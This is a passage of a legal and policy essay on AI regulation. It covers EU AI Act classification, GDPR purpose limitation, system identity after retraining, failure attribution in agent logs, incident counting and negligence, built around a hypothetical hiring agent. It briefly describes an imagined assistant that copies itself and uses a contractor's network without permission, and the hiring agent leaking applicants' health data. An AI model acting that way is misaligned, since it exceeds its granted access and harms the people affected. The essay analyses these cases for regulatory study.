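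The Commission assesses several components as one system if together they have a high-risk purpose or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The rule explicitly covers AI agents that carry out linked actions. Without it, a supplier could split the ranking of job applicants into three modules: one that extracts each applicant's years of experience, one that checks whether their degree matches the advertisement, and one that adds up points and sorts the totals. Each module would look procedural, although together they would decide who got an interview. Under the rule, the hiring agent is high-risk as a whole.

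Functions that are "genuinely separable" and don't feed into the decision are an exception. The module that extracts details from CVs feeds the ranking, so it belongs to the high-risk system. The email tool runs after the ranking and can't change it. If the supplier sold the email tool as a separate product, the high-risk duties would probably cover the ranking tool but not the email tool, which sent all twelve leaks. This is reasonable for a rule about fair access to jobs, but the applicants' privacy would depend on other laws.

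The employer can't avoid the classification by having a human approve every ranking. The Commission holds that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, though it can help show that the system's task is only preparatory. The profiling exception would probably apply to the agent anyway, since ranking applicants usually means predicting how well each would do the job. The exception can also apply when a system profiles people it wasn't built to assess. In one of the Commission's examples, a program checks recruiters' past decisions for inconsistencies, which would normally be exempt, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That counts as profiling the recruiters, so the program is high-risk.

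### Broad products and changes of purpose

Suppose the supplier advertises an assistant "for any office work" instead of an agent for recruitment. The draft guidelines treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding them. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service won't help if the advertisements show the assistant choosing between candidates. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules, because it could bring general-purpose chatbots and agents under them.

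The European Commission's reading fits awkwardly with the Act's definitions. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose. Yet the Commission says that a provider's broad description is especially likely to include a high-risk use if that use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider could object that foreseeing a use isn't the same as intending it. The Commission's best reply is that the provider wrote the broad description and profits from it, and that any other reading would reward providers for being vague.

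If the supplier does exclude recruitment consistently, the duties can pass to its customer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. (So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.) An employer that buys an agent for answering customers' emails and tells it to fill a vacancy could therefore become the provider of a recruitment system, and would have to arrange a conformity assessment of software it didn't build. The original provider must normally cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

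It isn't clear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. A recruiter who once pastes a CV into the assistant and asks for an opinion has used it for recruitment, but arguably hasn't changed its purpose. Connecting it permanently to the applications inbox looks more like a change. Counting a single request could turn thousands of employers into providers by accident, while counting only a permanent connection would let an employer rank 400 applicants through 400 separate requests and remain a deployer. The sensible test is whether the employer has made the assistant part of how it chooses staff, however many requests that takes. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

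### Purpose limitation in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also divides conduct by purpose. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data, sets that purpose, whereas under the AI Act the provider usually does. In the hiring case, the controller is the employer. Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways that are incompatible with them, a principle called purpose limitation.

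One of the Commission's examples of an exempt system is a tool that schedules interviews and lets candidates ask for a sign language interpreter. The hiring agent's applicants may have given their health information to request similar help. If the employer collected it for "arranging accessible interviews", the agent went beyond that purpose when it used the information to compare candidates, but if the employer collected it for "recruitment", the comparison looks like part of the original purpose. The broader description removes one legal obstacle to the comparison, but the GDPR still requires a special justification for using health data.

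The law therefore needs a rule about how specific a purpose must be. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, advised that a purpose must be detailed enough to show which kinds of processing it includes. It considered phrases such as "marketing purposes" and "future research" usually too vague. It accepted that one overall purpose can cover several related operations, as long as the controller doesn't use it to cover activities that are only remotely related. So "recruitment" could cover scheduling interviews and sending results. Whether it covers comparing applicants' illnesses depends largely on what applicants would reasonably expect, and few people who ask for an interpreter expect the request to affect their ranking.

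A controller that wants to use personal data for a new purpose usually has to check whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR's factors include how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. Most of these factors would weigh against an employer that reused interview requests in its rankings, since the data are sensitive and the applicant might not get the job as a result.

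Developers of general-purpose models face a harder version of the problem, because they collect training data before anyone knows what the model will be used for. In guidance from 2024, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that such a developer can't list every future use. It considers the purpose specific enough if the developer states the type of model and the capabilities it could foreseeably have. For example, "developing a large language model that can answer questions, translate and summarise" would be specific enough, but "developing a generative AI model" would not. This compromise is workable, but it gives the public little idea of what will happen to their data, because a single capability such as classifying text covers both filtering spam and rejecting job applicants.

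In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board told authorities to decide case by case whether developing a model and deploying it are separate purposes. If they are, an employer that deploys the model needs its own justification for processing personal data and can't rely on the developer's.

Under both laws, a vague description counts against whoever wrote it. A supplier that describes its product too broadly may have sold a high-risk system, and an employer that describes its purpose too broadly may never have had a valid purpose.

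### Testing a model without a single purpose

A conformity assessment checks whether a system works properly for its intended purpose. Wang and colleagues explain why this is easier for a system built for one task. Suppose an engineer trains a program only to predict which applicants will pass a typing test. Its target is obvious, its scope is limited to applicants for typing jobs, and its evaluation is reproducible, since another evaluator with the same applicants and accuracy measure should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no such built-in target, because its initial training taught it to predict missing text, not to do a particular job.

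The same model may write children's stories, legal documents and software. A regulator might worry about unsuitable content in the stories, breaches of confidentiality in the legal documents and security holes in the software. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule covering all three has to leave out the details that make each one risky, so it becomes "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Some legislators have mistakenly written rules for one kind of AI that cover another. A New Mexico bill defines AI as technology that can generate content, but requires companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind its outputs. A company can disclose these factors for a credit-scoring program that uses income and payment history, but doing so is much harder for a language model that learned from an enormous collection of text.

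One response is to test a general-purpose system for every high-risk purpose it might serve. Annex III has 25 entries, or 30 if the six kinds of critical infrastructure are counted separately, and the employment entries alone range from job advertisements to dismissals. The provider of the "any office work" assistant could rule out many of these, such as border control, but a long list would remain. It could instead test only the uses it is prepared to support and clearly exclude the rest. This seems better, provided its customers know that they become responsible if they use it for an excluded purpose.

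Even a well-defined purpose doesn't describe everything a system will do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw on studies of work, which have repeatedly found that employees do more than their prescribed tasks, and compare this with the difference between a program's specification and what happens when it runs. Mentioning strangers' illnesses was not part of the hiring agent's prescribed task, so a test of whether it notifies applicants correctly might miss it. An evaluator has to test for harmful behavior beyond the stated purpose as well as for success at that purpose.

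### Regulating the use, the model, the company or the degree of generality

A legislator who finds purposes difficult to pin down could choose another target for regulation.

Wang and colleagues would mostly keep regulating uses. An unfair ranking harms an applicant just as much whether it came from a language model or a spreadsheet, and in many places employment law already prohibits discrimination in hiring. But under this approach, the three descriptions of the hiring agent lead to different duties unless the law adds a rule about combined systems. Wang and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole "risk chain" for a use, including the points outside the AI system where somebody could prevent harm, which avoids some of this problem. If the employer had blocked every program that writes to applicants from reading the medical notes, the notes would not have leaked, however anyone divided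 the agent's work into uses.

Lists of uses are least helpful when the danger comes from uses that no provider would declare, such as making biological weapons. That is a strong reason to regulate some models directly. Another reason is that the developer can correct a fault once, before it reaches thousands of products. But a regulator then has to decide what counts as one model. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model is still general-purpose after someone trains it further for a particular job, which is called fine-tuning. If 1,000 customers each fine-tune the same model, there could be one model to assess or 1,001. A regulator that assessed only the original would miss cases where customers had removed safeguards, but assessing all of them would repeat nearly the same work a thousand times.

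Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with a trigger such as how much it spends on AI research. This approach is attractive because a company's security, staffing and attitude to risk affect everything it builds, including models it never releases. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already contains some duties of this kind. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who sign must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

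A company can also divide itself to avoid a rule. If the rule applies above €500 million in revenue, a developer with €800 million could set up two subsidiaries with €400 million each. California's 2025 law on frontier AI prevents this by counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. Dividing responsibility within a company creates a similar problem. If one manager is responsible for "privacy risks" and another for "risks from agents", each may assume that the other is dealing with an agent that leaks medical notes. And a regulator can't tell from a developer's revenue or risk culture whether its model ranks applicants well.

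El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer specialised systems to general ones. They object that the AI Act restricts some specialised models more than models claimed to have general abilities, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye. Specialised systems are easier to specify and therefore easier to test. They can also limit the damage from an attack, whereas a breach of a large set of connected services can endanger every customer, even those who use only some of the services.

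El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider several arguments against specialised AI systems. One is that narrow, repetitive work harms people's mental health, but this doesn't apply to software. A stronger objection comes from Stein's paradox, a result in statistics. When estimating three or more quantities at once, there is always a method that combines the data and has a smaller expected total squared error than estimating each quantity only from its own data. For ten quantities, each measured once with a variance of 1, the separate estimates have an expected total squared error of 10. The standard combined method's expected error is always below 10, and is 2 in the best case. This suggests that a system trained on many kinds of work could beat ten specialised ones. They reply that combined training may need far more computing power, makes it easier to identify people by cross-referencing data,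 and lets someone who plants false data in one field damage performance in others.

The proposal is less drastic than it sounds, because how specialised a system is depends on the services it offers to outsiders. A recruitment product that contains a large language model could still qualify as specialised, as long as customers can't use it for anything else. But the legislator would have to decide how narrow a specialism must be. Recruitment is one service to an employer, yet it includes advertising, ranking, scheduling and letter-writing, each of which some companies sell separately.

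For harms like the twelve leaks, regulating the use seems best, since the harm depends heavily on which files the agent can open and whom it writes to. For catastrophic misuse, regulating the model or its developer makes more sense, because no customer will declare that purpose and waiting to see how people use the model could mean acting too late. Requiring specialised systems is reasonable for AI sold in fields where mistakes are especially harmful, but requiring them everywhere would probably sacrifice too much.

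### When a modified system is still the same system

Because a provider could change a system after it is approved for a purpose, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The Act exempts many systems that were on the market before its cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly.

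Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that these rules assume a theory of identity without stating it. The paper's example is a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease that mostly affects older people, the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and adds explanations of what would have changed a patient's result. For example, an explanation might tell a low-priority patient's family that she would have had high priority if she were ten years older and her illness-severity score were below four. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. The provider says it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians think it is a new one that needs a full assessment. The provider has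 licensed the program to twelve healthcare institutions, so the answer also affects whether evidence from one applies to the others.

A system's identity can't depend on its parts staying the same, or every retraining would create a new system. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats retraining as part of the nature of modern AI systems and looks for an account of identity that allows a system to survive it. The theory has three components. The techno-function is what the designers built the system to do. The trustworthiness profile is the set of commitments the system must meet to count as working properly, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The trustworthiness level is how well it meets them at a given time. In the 2026 version, a system at one time is the same system at another if all three components are the same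 at both times.

On this test, the emergency program probably became a different system, because the fairness constraints and explanations changed its profile and the provider apparently hadn't planned for them. If the changes made by the hospital's engineers amounted to a substantial modification, Article 25 would make the hospital the provider of its own version.

Ferrario also asks when two systems count as the same at a single time. In one example, a vendor offers facial recognition systems A and B to two airports. They use the same underlying models and are equally accurate, but A is faster and costs much more. The airport authorities say that the two are the same product, because passengers have to queue anyway. The vendor disagrees. In Ferrario's theory, A and B differ only if speed belongs to the profile. Otherwise they are the same, and the authorities have good grounds for refusing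 to pay extra. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for such cases and mostly leaves them to sector-specific rules and technical standards.

The theory fits the structure of the Act well, but two features would cause trouble. The first is the requirement that the level stay the same. Taken literally, it means a system ceases to exist whenever its accuracy drops by a hundredth of a point. Ferrario's 2025 paper requires only "compatible" levels, which is more realistic, but a series of compatible changes can add up to an incompatible one. Suppose a drop of up to one point is compatible, and the hiring agent's accuracy starts at 95% and falls by half a point with each weekly update. Every version is compatible with the one before, yet after ten weeks accuracy is 90%. An auditor should instead compare each version with the one that passed the conformity assessment. The third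 update would then fail, because accuracy would have dropped by 1.5 points.

The other problem is that the level averages all the commitments into one number. If the hiring agent scores 90 for accuracy and 70 for privacy, its level is 80. An update that raises accuracy to 98 and lowers privacy to 62 leaves the level unchanged, so the agent would count as the same system although it now leaks more private information. Checking each commitment separately would prevent this.

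Ferrario notes that people can also specify a techno-function at a finer or coarser grain, and that a broader description picks out a wider kind of system. If the hiring agent's function is "writing emails", an update that lets it choose whom to reject might look like a new feature of the same system. If its function is "telling applicants about decisions that people have made", the same update creates a different system. Ferrario recommends that providers state intended purposes more precisely and in a form that others can test. For example, an auditor can check the agent's logs against the purpose "ranks applicants for office jobs by their qualifications and experience, without using health information", but not against "supports recruitment".

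## Finding the faulty step and counting incidents

An auditor who checks the hiring agent's logs against its stated purpose can find only what the software recorded. If she finds that twelve emails disclosed health information, she will want to know which step caused the leaks. Somebody must also decide how many incidents to report.

### What the logs contain

Monitoring software for agents commonly records activity at three levels. A session covers a whole conversation or job, such as the night's recruitment. A trace covers everything the system did in response to one request, such as "write to applicant 212". Each trace consists of spans. A span records a single operation, with its start time, its end time and a link to the larger operation it belongs to. An engineer can follow these links from a faulty email back to the request that led to it.

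OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for such records, omits the text of prompts and responses by default. The auditor might therefore see that the agent opened a file at 2.13 and sent an email at 2.14, but not what the email said. This default is sensible because a full log would be another copy of twelve people's medical details. The email tool would also record all twelve emails as successes, since it delivered them. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an agent can fail silently and produce unsafe output later, unlike a traditional program, which raises an error at the point of failure.

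If the employer keeps one line per vacancy ("400 emails sent, 12 complaints"), the auditor can calculate the 3% failure rate but can't tell whether the agent made one mistake or twelve. With one line per email, she might notice that all twelve went out between 2.00 and 2.20, which suggests a common cause. With spans, she might find that all twelve used a template the agent wrote at 1.58. She can calculate totals from detailed records, but not the reverse. The detailed records also need to be linked to each other, and those in Anthropic's study of tool calls weren't.

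Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For recruitment systems, these duties start on 2 December 2027 under the EU's amending regulation.

The Act doesn't define how much activity makes up one event. For remote biometric identification, it requires logs to show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. It has no such list for recruitment, so a supplier could claim that one entry per vacancy is enough. That would be a poor reading, because nobody could identify a leak of medical notes from such an entry. It is less clear whether the Act requires an entry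 per email or per tool call.

### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition of a faulty step that most later work uses. Write τ for a trajectory, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Now replace a mistake at step t with a correct action, and call the new trajectory τ′. The mistake is decisive if and only if

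Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

so that correcting it turns failure into success. If a trajectory contains several decisive mistakes, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) also look for the earliest error that caused the failure.

Suppose the supplier built the hiring agent from three smaller agents: a reader that summarises each file, a writer that drafts the email and a checker that approves it. The reader copies a health note into a summary, the writer pastes it into an email to somebody else, and the checker approves the email. Correcting any one of these mistakes would have prevented the leak, so all three are decisive, and the definition selects the reader's because it came first. That suits an engineer who wants to stop errors before they spread,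 but it suits an employer less well if he paid extra for a checker whose only job was to catch such emails.

Merging two steps in the log can change which step is blamed. Suppose the writer uses the reader's faulty summary in good faith but also attaches a stranger's medical file. Correcting only one of these mistakes would not stop the email from leaking health information, because the summary and the attachment each leak some. The earliest decisive step is therefore the checker's approval, since a refusal would have stopped the email. If the log instead records reading and writing as a single step called "prepare email", correcting that step repairs both mistakes, so it becomes the earliest decisive step. The blame moves from the checker to the preparation, although the agents did the same things.

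Which step is at fault also depends on what happens after the correction. It seems better to correct one step and let the agents continue as they otherwise would than to correct the later steps too. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the reader also repairs the writer's attachment, so the reader is at fault after all. But then a harmless mistake at the start would be decisive too, since correcting it and everything after it would also produce a success.

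Engineers can do this in practice. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a method called DoVer, which changes an intermediate state of a run and checks whether the failure disappears. One successful rerun proves little, though, because agents behave partly at random. Suppose an engineer reruns the job 20 times from the reader's step without changing anything, and the leak recurs 12 times. She then corrects the step and reruns the job another 20 times, and the leak occurs twice. The mistake apparently raised the chance of a leak from about 10% to about 60%. She has to choose a cut-off to decide whether the mistake was decisive.

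### How well people and models find the step

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed attempts to answer practical questions, many of which required browsing the web or reading files. The logs came from 127 systems. An algorithm designed 126 of these, and each produced one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and ran to as many as 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

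The researchers then asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to find the same answers in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the averages across both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
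|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, therefore come from different methods. Some gap is inevitable, because a method that finds the right step also finds the right agent, but can find the agent without finding the step. The 14.2% also gives the 58 long logs the same total weight as the 126 short ones. Weighting every log equally raises it to about 16.5%, but also raises the score for guessing to about 14.4%. All three methods almost never found the exact step on logs of 93 to 130 steps, and the hiring agent's night contains about 6,000 tool calls.

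The methods did better on less demanding questions. In the long logs, reading everything at once found the exact step about 4% of the time but came within five steps 43% of the time. A random guess in a 50-step log would come that close about 21% of the time. Reading one step at a time did better at finding the exact step or coming within one step of it, but worse when larger errors were allowed. So an engineer who merges steps into larger blocks may also have to change her method. All three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall, which may be enough to decide what to repair first.

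*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that the low scores partly reflect a false assumption that each failure has one correct answer. For the paper, three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and flagged every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anybody flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8% and only one flagged 56.1%. On average, when one expert flagged a step, each of the others also flagged it slightly less than half the time.

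Some of this disagreement was about the right way to do the job. In one of their examples, an analyst faults a step because they expect the agents to search the web first, while another analyst accepts it because they think starting with code is fine. The instructions may also have contributed, since experts who can flag any number of steps may differ in how strict they are. Zhang and colleagues' experts had to choose one step and talk until they agreed, which produces a single label even when the case is ambiguous.

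In et al. had models produce several answers and ranked steps by how often the answers included them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. They conclude that models are better at this than earlier tests suggested. The models are useful for suggesting where to look, but ranking steps well is a different task from finding the decisive one, so these results don't show that the earlier scores were wrong.

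### Where observers see boundaries

People divide the same activity differently, so disagreement starts before anyone assigns blame. In experiments by the psychologist Darren Newtson in the 1970s, people watched films of everyday behaviour and pressed a button whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. Jeffrey Zacks, Barbara Tversky and Gowri Iyer (2001) showed viewers films of activities such as making a bed and asked them to mark either the smallest or the largest units that seemed natural. The boundaries of large units tended to coincide with those of small ones, which suggests that people see activity as nested parts, like the spans in a trace.

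In these studies, observers agree on boundaries far more than chance would predict, but not completely, and some people mark many more boundaries than others. Zacks and other colleagues later proposed that people perceive a boundary when they can no longer predict what will happen next. If that is right, an auditor who knows recruitment well may see fewer steps in the hiring agent's night of work than one who doesn't.

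The size of the steps may also affect how much reviewers blame the agent. Newtson found that people who marked small units of behaviour were more confident in their impressions of the person they watched, and more inclined to explain the behaviour by character than by situation. An auditor who reads the log span by span might similarly blame the agent more than one who reads an hourly summary. These experiments used films of people, so a company should test the effect on its own reviewers before relying on it. It could at least give all reviewers the same instructions on step size.

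### Which AI acted

So far "the reader" and "the writer" have been names in a log. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask what such names refer to in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a home internet assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Months later, the FBI finds that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The story could involve one AI agent, eighteen, or more, and some of them no longer exist.

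Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification connects each action to a human who can answer for it, such as the employer or the supplier. *Thick* identification divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so the law can deter each unit directly. They argue the law needs both, because the people in charge often can't predict or monitor what their agents do.

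Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each official action would need a digital certificate linking it to the owners. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so those in charge would have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that respond to penalties.

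The certificates are a good idea even without the rest of the proposal, because an auditor could use them to trace the twelve emails to a responsible person. The prediction about coherent goals is more speculative. An owner could also put risky work into an A-corp with almost no assets, as some people already do with ordinary companies, so a penalty would deter very little.

### When a failure becomes an incident

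The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, has detailed rules for dividing failures into entries. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The system must have played an important part, so editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An entry covers a specific event or a connected series of events. News reports about the same event share an entry, and a later lawsuit about it doesn't create another.

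A *variant* is a separate incident that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If a second employer's copy of the hiring agent leaked medical notes for the same reason, the second leak would normally be a variant of the original incident. The AI Incident Database introduced variants to handle a growing number of reports. Its collection had grown from under 100 incidents in late 2020 to over 400 in late 2022.

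Under these rules, the twelve disclosures are probably one incident, because they happened on one night, at one employer, through one system. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create entries merely to count every post or victim in a campaign. But if one disclosure led to a separately documented harm, such as an applicant losing her current job, it could have its own entry in addition to the one for the whole night. If nobody published anything about the emails, the count would be zero.

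Whether a prevented harm counts as a near miss depends on what prevented it. Suppose a thirteenth faulty email never reached its recipient. If a passing colleague noticed it and unplugged the machine, that is a near miss and can count as an incident. If the agent's own checker blocked the email, that usually isn't a near miss, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. A supplier could therefore record fewer near misses by adding safeguards, even if its model makes as many mistakes as before.

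*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 750 incidents by the database's editors, also describes cases that are hard to catalogue. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because the authorities took many children into foster care. The database has one entry for the scandal, but each family could have had its own. Other harms have no identifiable victims. If a video site recommends election fraud stories mainly to people who already doubt the result, the harm may be to society as a whole. The database includes such cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

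They also point out that some facts can't be obtained. No one can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and logs may be incomplete or missing. They recommend recording which facts are known and which are only likely.

### Official definitions

OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Each of the twelve leaks is an event, and together the night's leaks are a series of events, so they can be counted as twelve incidents or one under this definition.

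The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" similarly, and the European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance that it wants to align incident monitoring with the OECD's work where possible. Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The leaks probably fall under fundamental rights, which include data protection. Because malfunctions are counted rather than harms, twelve leaks caused by one bad template look like one serious incident, but twelve leaks caused by unrelated mistakes could be counted separately.

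*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for an incident involving critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If the employer discovered the leaks one at a time over six weeks, each leak would have its own deadline if counted separately, while a single deadline would run from the first discovery if they were counted together. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, which makes it practical to treat the night as one incident. The provider must also investigate, and can't alter the system in ways that might affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities.

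The provider reports to the authorities of the countries where the incident occurred. If the twelve applicants live in three countries, one incident might produce three reports, though the Act doesn't say whether a leak occurs where the software runs or where the victim lives. The underlying model's developer may also have to file a report, because developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that would classify the hiring agent as high-risk start in December 2027.

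European data protection law already applies, and it normally requires a company to notify the authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours. Official guidance allows one "bundled" notice for several breaches if they involve the same type of data and happened in the same way within a fairly short time. The employer could have twelve breaches but file only one notice.

American state laws on advanced AI mostly concern much larger harms. California's 2025 law requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, sets a 72-hour limit. None of the twelve leaks would count as an incident under either law.

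The Californian definition depends partly on the term "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident". The law doesn't define "single incident". If a faulty model injured 60 people in one hospital on one day, the injuries would probably count as one incident. If it injured one person in each of 60 hospitals over a year, the developer could argue that these were 60 incidents, each far below the threshold. It seems better to group injuries by their common cause, since the law exists to find dangerous models and both cases are evidence of the same danger.

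| Rule | Count for the night |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1, or 0 without a public report |
| OECD definition | 1 or 12 |
| EU serious incident (from December 2027) | 1 if there was a common cause, otherwise up to 12 |
| EU data protection law | 12 breaches, probably in 1 notice |
| California and New York AI laws | 0 |

### Comparing totals

If one database lists 800 incidents and another lists 3,000, the second hasn't necessarily recorded more harm. Paeth and colleagues' 750 incidents were based on more than 3,000 reports, so a database that counted reports would have had a total at least four times as large for the same events. A company's recorded number of incidents may also change without any new harm if an editor merges two entries for that company.

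*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the two leading databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, rely mainly on news and trade media. They therefore miss much of what happens inside private organisations, and Atherton and McGregor expect well-known companies and English-language stories to be overrepresented. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) addresses how software can help editors match new reports to existing incidents. But the total will be too low if the program matches reports too readily and too high if it matches too few.

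Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose one database contains 600 incidents, another contains 500, and 200 appear in both. The second database contains a third of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there are about 1,500 in total. This works only if the databases divide events into incidents in the same way and are compiled independently. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers will overlap more than independent ones would, so the true total is probably higher.

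Turning an incident count into a rate requires a denominator that measures exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. Suppose a database lists 12 incidents for supplier A, which has 10,000 employers using its agent, and 3 for supplier B, which has 500. A has the lower rate, at 1.2 incidents per 1,000 employers against 6 for B. But if B's employers each fill twenty times as many vacancies as A's, B has the lower rate per vacancy.

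The reporting rate matters just as much. If the database contains 5% of A's incidents and 50% of B's, the true numbers are 240 and 6, or 24 and 12 per 1,000 employers, and A is worse again. For a fair comparison, suppliers would have to publish how much people use their agents and define incidents in the same way. Somebody would also have to check a random sample of each supplier's logs to estimate how many incidents never reach the database.

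## How liability law describes the conduct and the harm

An incident database can list the night's twelve leaks without anybody deciding who was at fault. An applicant who sues for negligence has to prove fault. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Each side will describe the breach, the harm and the relevant period of time in the way that suits it, and any of these descriptions can decide the case. (Courts are often reluctant to award compensation in negligence for distress or purely financial loss, so a real applicant might rely on data protection law instead.)

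### Which precaution was missing

Mark Grady argued in *Untaken Precautions* (1989) that a negligence case usually depends on a particular precaution that the defendant didn't take, and that the claimant chooses which one. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel, 2007) quotes Bruce Chapman's statement that the claimant must then prove that the precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it.

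American courts sometimes judge reasonableness by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the employer should have expected 3% of the agent's emails to leak health information, each leak does €1,000 of harm, and a recruiter who earns €30 an hour can check one email a minute. Suppose also that restricting the email tool would have cost €2,000, and doing the job without an agent would have cost €15,000.

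| Precaution the employer didn't take | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the 2.14 email before it went out | €0.50 | €30 | Yes |
| Reading all 400 emails | €200 | €12,000 | Yes |
| Stopping the email tool from opening medical notes | €2,000 | €12,000 | Yes |
| Doing the whole job without an agent | €15,000 | €12,000 | No |

A claimant may well win if she complains that a check was missing, but she will lose if she argues that the employer should never have used an agent. She also has to choose a precaution that would have helped in her own case. If she mentioned her illness in her covering letter, keeping the email tool away from medical notes would have made no difference. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) lists failure to identify an untaken precaution among the reasons judges rule for defendants, except where the accident itself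 is enough to suggest negligence.

A court can also divide a single precaution into parts. In *Accidents and Aggregates* (2018), Fennell discusses a cricket club that has no fence. A ball flies out at a height of seven feet ten inches and kills a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected harm, so the club looks negligent. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and prevented $1,100 of that harm, while the last two would have cost $200 and prevented only $100. A careful club would therefore have stopped at six feet, and the ball would have cleared its fence. The pedestrian's family would win if the court considered the fence as a whole, but not if it considered the fence foot by foot.

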